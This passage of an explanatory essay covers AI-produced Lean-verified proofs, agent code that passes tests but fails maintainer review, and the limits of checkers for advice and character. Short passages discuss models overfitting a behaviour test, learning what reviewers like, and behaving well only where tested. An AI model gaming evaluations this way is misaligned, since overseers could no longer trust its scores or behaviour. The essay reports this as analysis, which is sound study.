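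The 111-page paper contains more than Lean checked:

| Statement in the paper | Checked in Lean? |
|---|---|
| $\omega = 9/4$ over every field, for programs that add, subtract and multiply | yes |
| The same result for programs that may also divide | no |
| Multiplying $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, for every $n$ from 2 upwards | no |

Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, a program can avoid division without changing the exponent. The statement about every $n$ is weak for small matrices. For 4×4 matrices, it shows only that at least 12 multiplications are needed, so it does not settle whether 47 are enough.

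*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, December 5, 2026) reported an independent rebuild of the 257,771-line Lean proof. Two separate checking programs accepted the proof, and the auditors found no hidden assumptions. OpenAI's paper relies on companion manuscripts for one step, but the Lean version proves that step itself.

### Determinants and permanents

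The day before the matrix result, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2×2 matrix, the determinant is $a_{11}a_{22} - a_{12}a_{21}$ and the permanent is $a_{11}a_{22} + a_{12}a_{21}$.

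A computer can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, meaning that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound, in which $c$ is a positive constant:

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

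The exponent on the right grows without limit, but very slowly. If the logarithm is to base 2, the exponent is $10c$ when $n$ is $2^{1000}$. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and that the best known method takes about $2^n$ steps. The gap between the lower bound and the best known method is therefore still enormous.

Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a higher standard of certainty than journals normally demand. Progress on the permanent was fast. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, had listed a lower bound of order $n^4/\log n$ that applied only to formulas, which cannot reuse intermediate results.

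These successes come from a much larger number of attempts. According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 research problems by late November. Its collection then contained 730 manuscripts on 375 topics, or roughly one topic for every eleven problems.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Because Lean checks the proof, people don't have to check a quarter of a million lines, but someone still has to read the statement being proved. For the matrix result, Maier found that statement short and readable. It defines what a program may do, counts each operation as one unit and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. If any of these definitions were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a different claim.

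A formal proof can also differ slightly from the written one. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the time needed to solve certain logic problems. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Both versions refute the hypothesis, but anyone who builds on the stronger bound relies on a part Lean did not check.

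A more serious mistake is a theorem that is true only because it applies to nothing. The lower-bound paper implies that any Boolean circuit of simple logic gates needs more than a fixed multiple of $N$ gates to test whether the words in a list of $N$ bits are all different. If the formal definitions accidentally made this test impossible for any circuit, the theorem would be true but worthless. Go Check Yourself ruled this out by constructing a circuit that performs the test and proving in Lean that it works. The auditors also formalized the step from OpenAI's networks to ordinary circuits, which the lower-bound paper had only described in words.

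About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had Lean proofs in late November. A missing Lean proof does not make an argument doubtful, because some facts are obvious on paper but tedious to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a simple combination of logical operations runs in a reasonable time on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But errors can go unnoticed without formalization. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error.

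Some mathematicians now wait for software to check a proof before they announce the result. When Tristan Buckmaster announced results on the equations of fluid flow in September, he held one back because its Lean verification had not finished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

### Whether the result matters

Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the circuit result while reading the proof; OpenAI had not pointed it out in its paper (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, citing *New Scientist*). All earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to the length of the input. The new one grows faster, which researchers had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The model had proved the result as a step toward something else, and its task did not require it to recognize that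 the step was important. Zamir concluded that people still have to decide which questions and ideas matter.

Experts also have to judge how important a result is, even when everyone agrees on the proof. Computational Complexity called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result in the field so far. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described it as interesting mostly to complexity theorists for now. These views are compatible, and Lean can't be used to choose between them. Epoch AI rates the search for a 47-multiplication method as only moderately interesting and warns that more computing power might find one without giving any mathematical insight.

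### Software that passes its tests

A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, who also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and comes with adequate tests of its own.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of the passing changes was ready to merge into the project. It estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

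In the later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed changes written by newer agents for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had been merged into the projects. The agents could not revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would, so the study measures their first submissions rather than the best they could do.

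Tests can also reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited had this fault. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's model often failed, so faulty tests were probably less common in the benchmark as a whole.

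In training, tests that accept unreadable code would give a model no reason to write readable code. Tests that reject correct solutions would penalize good work and favor a model that remembers the solution the test's author had in mind. Both problems can arise without the model cheating or tampering with the checker.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. Even the best public models therefore still fail to meet a maintainer's standard about half the time on difficult work. Comparing these scores with METR's would not measure how much agents have improved, because the tasks differ.

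This kind of grade measures what people want more fully than tests do, but it relies more on human judgment. Two maintainers may disagree about the same change, and a model trained on the grade could learn what reviewers like instead of what keeps a project working. Developers could measure some of what maintainers want by counting the faults a change causes over the next year, but they would have to wait for the result.

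### Slow outcomes and disputed outcomes

Advice and policy often lack a quick checker, both because their effects can be slow and hard to measure and because people may value those effects differently. Suppose a language model recommends a lower speed limit for a city. Officials could count crashes for several years and estimate how many the change prevented. People would broadly agree on what to count, but other changes in traffic would make the estimate uncertain. Even with perfect data, people could still disagree about whether fewer crashes justify longer journeys.

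When an outcome takes a long time to measure, developers can sometimes predict it instead. AlphaDev's developers did this with running times, but they could always measure more programs. A city might get one usable trial every few years, which is too few to train or correct such a prediction. When people dispute the outcome, a better prediction does not help, because someone still has to choose whose judgment counts. A high score then means only that the system's output matches that person's or group's judgment.

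A proof can settle some questions in mathematics, but not others, such as how important the VP ≠ VNP result was. After the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP, a related and more famous conjecture, from 95% to 96%. A future proof could show whether he was right, so this is a slow outcome.

### How far progress carries over

The lack of a checker would matter less if training on checked tasks also improved performance on tasks without one, but the evidence for this so far is mixed. For example, the first round of training on checked answers did little to improve DeepSeek-R1's open-ended conversation.

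OpenAI's proofs suggest that, even within mathematics, a model can be good at finding proofs without being good at explaining them. Zamir called the November paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", and readers had made similar complaints about the October manuscripts. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is clearly explained. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow suggests that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing up proofs. He adds that early versions of human proofs are often hard to read too. His comparison is one expert's impression of two models with different training, so it cannot show that rewarding correct answers makes explanations worse.

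Good character is harder still to check, because a model can behave well in every situation that its developers test and badly in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models, compared several ways to train for it. Training a model directly on cases like those in one test of behavior improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. The model had overfit the test, much as a program can overfit its visible tests.

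Other training carried over to situations less like the training itself. After learning to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a model almost never misbehaved in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Giving advice and acting well are different tasks, so the model had not simply practised for the test. Stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. These materials give reasons and examples that people have chosen, but they don't score the result of an attempt as a game of Go does.

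In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is the team's general judgment, not the result of a controlled experiment, and it is compatible with the May study, in which some methods generalized and others did not. To find out which methods work, developers have to test models in situations unlike those used in training, and each test covers only a sample of what a model may encounter.
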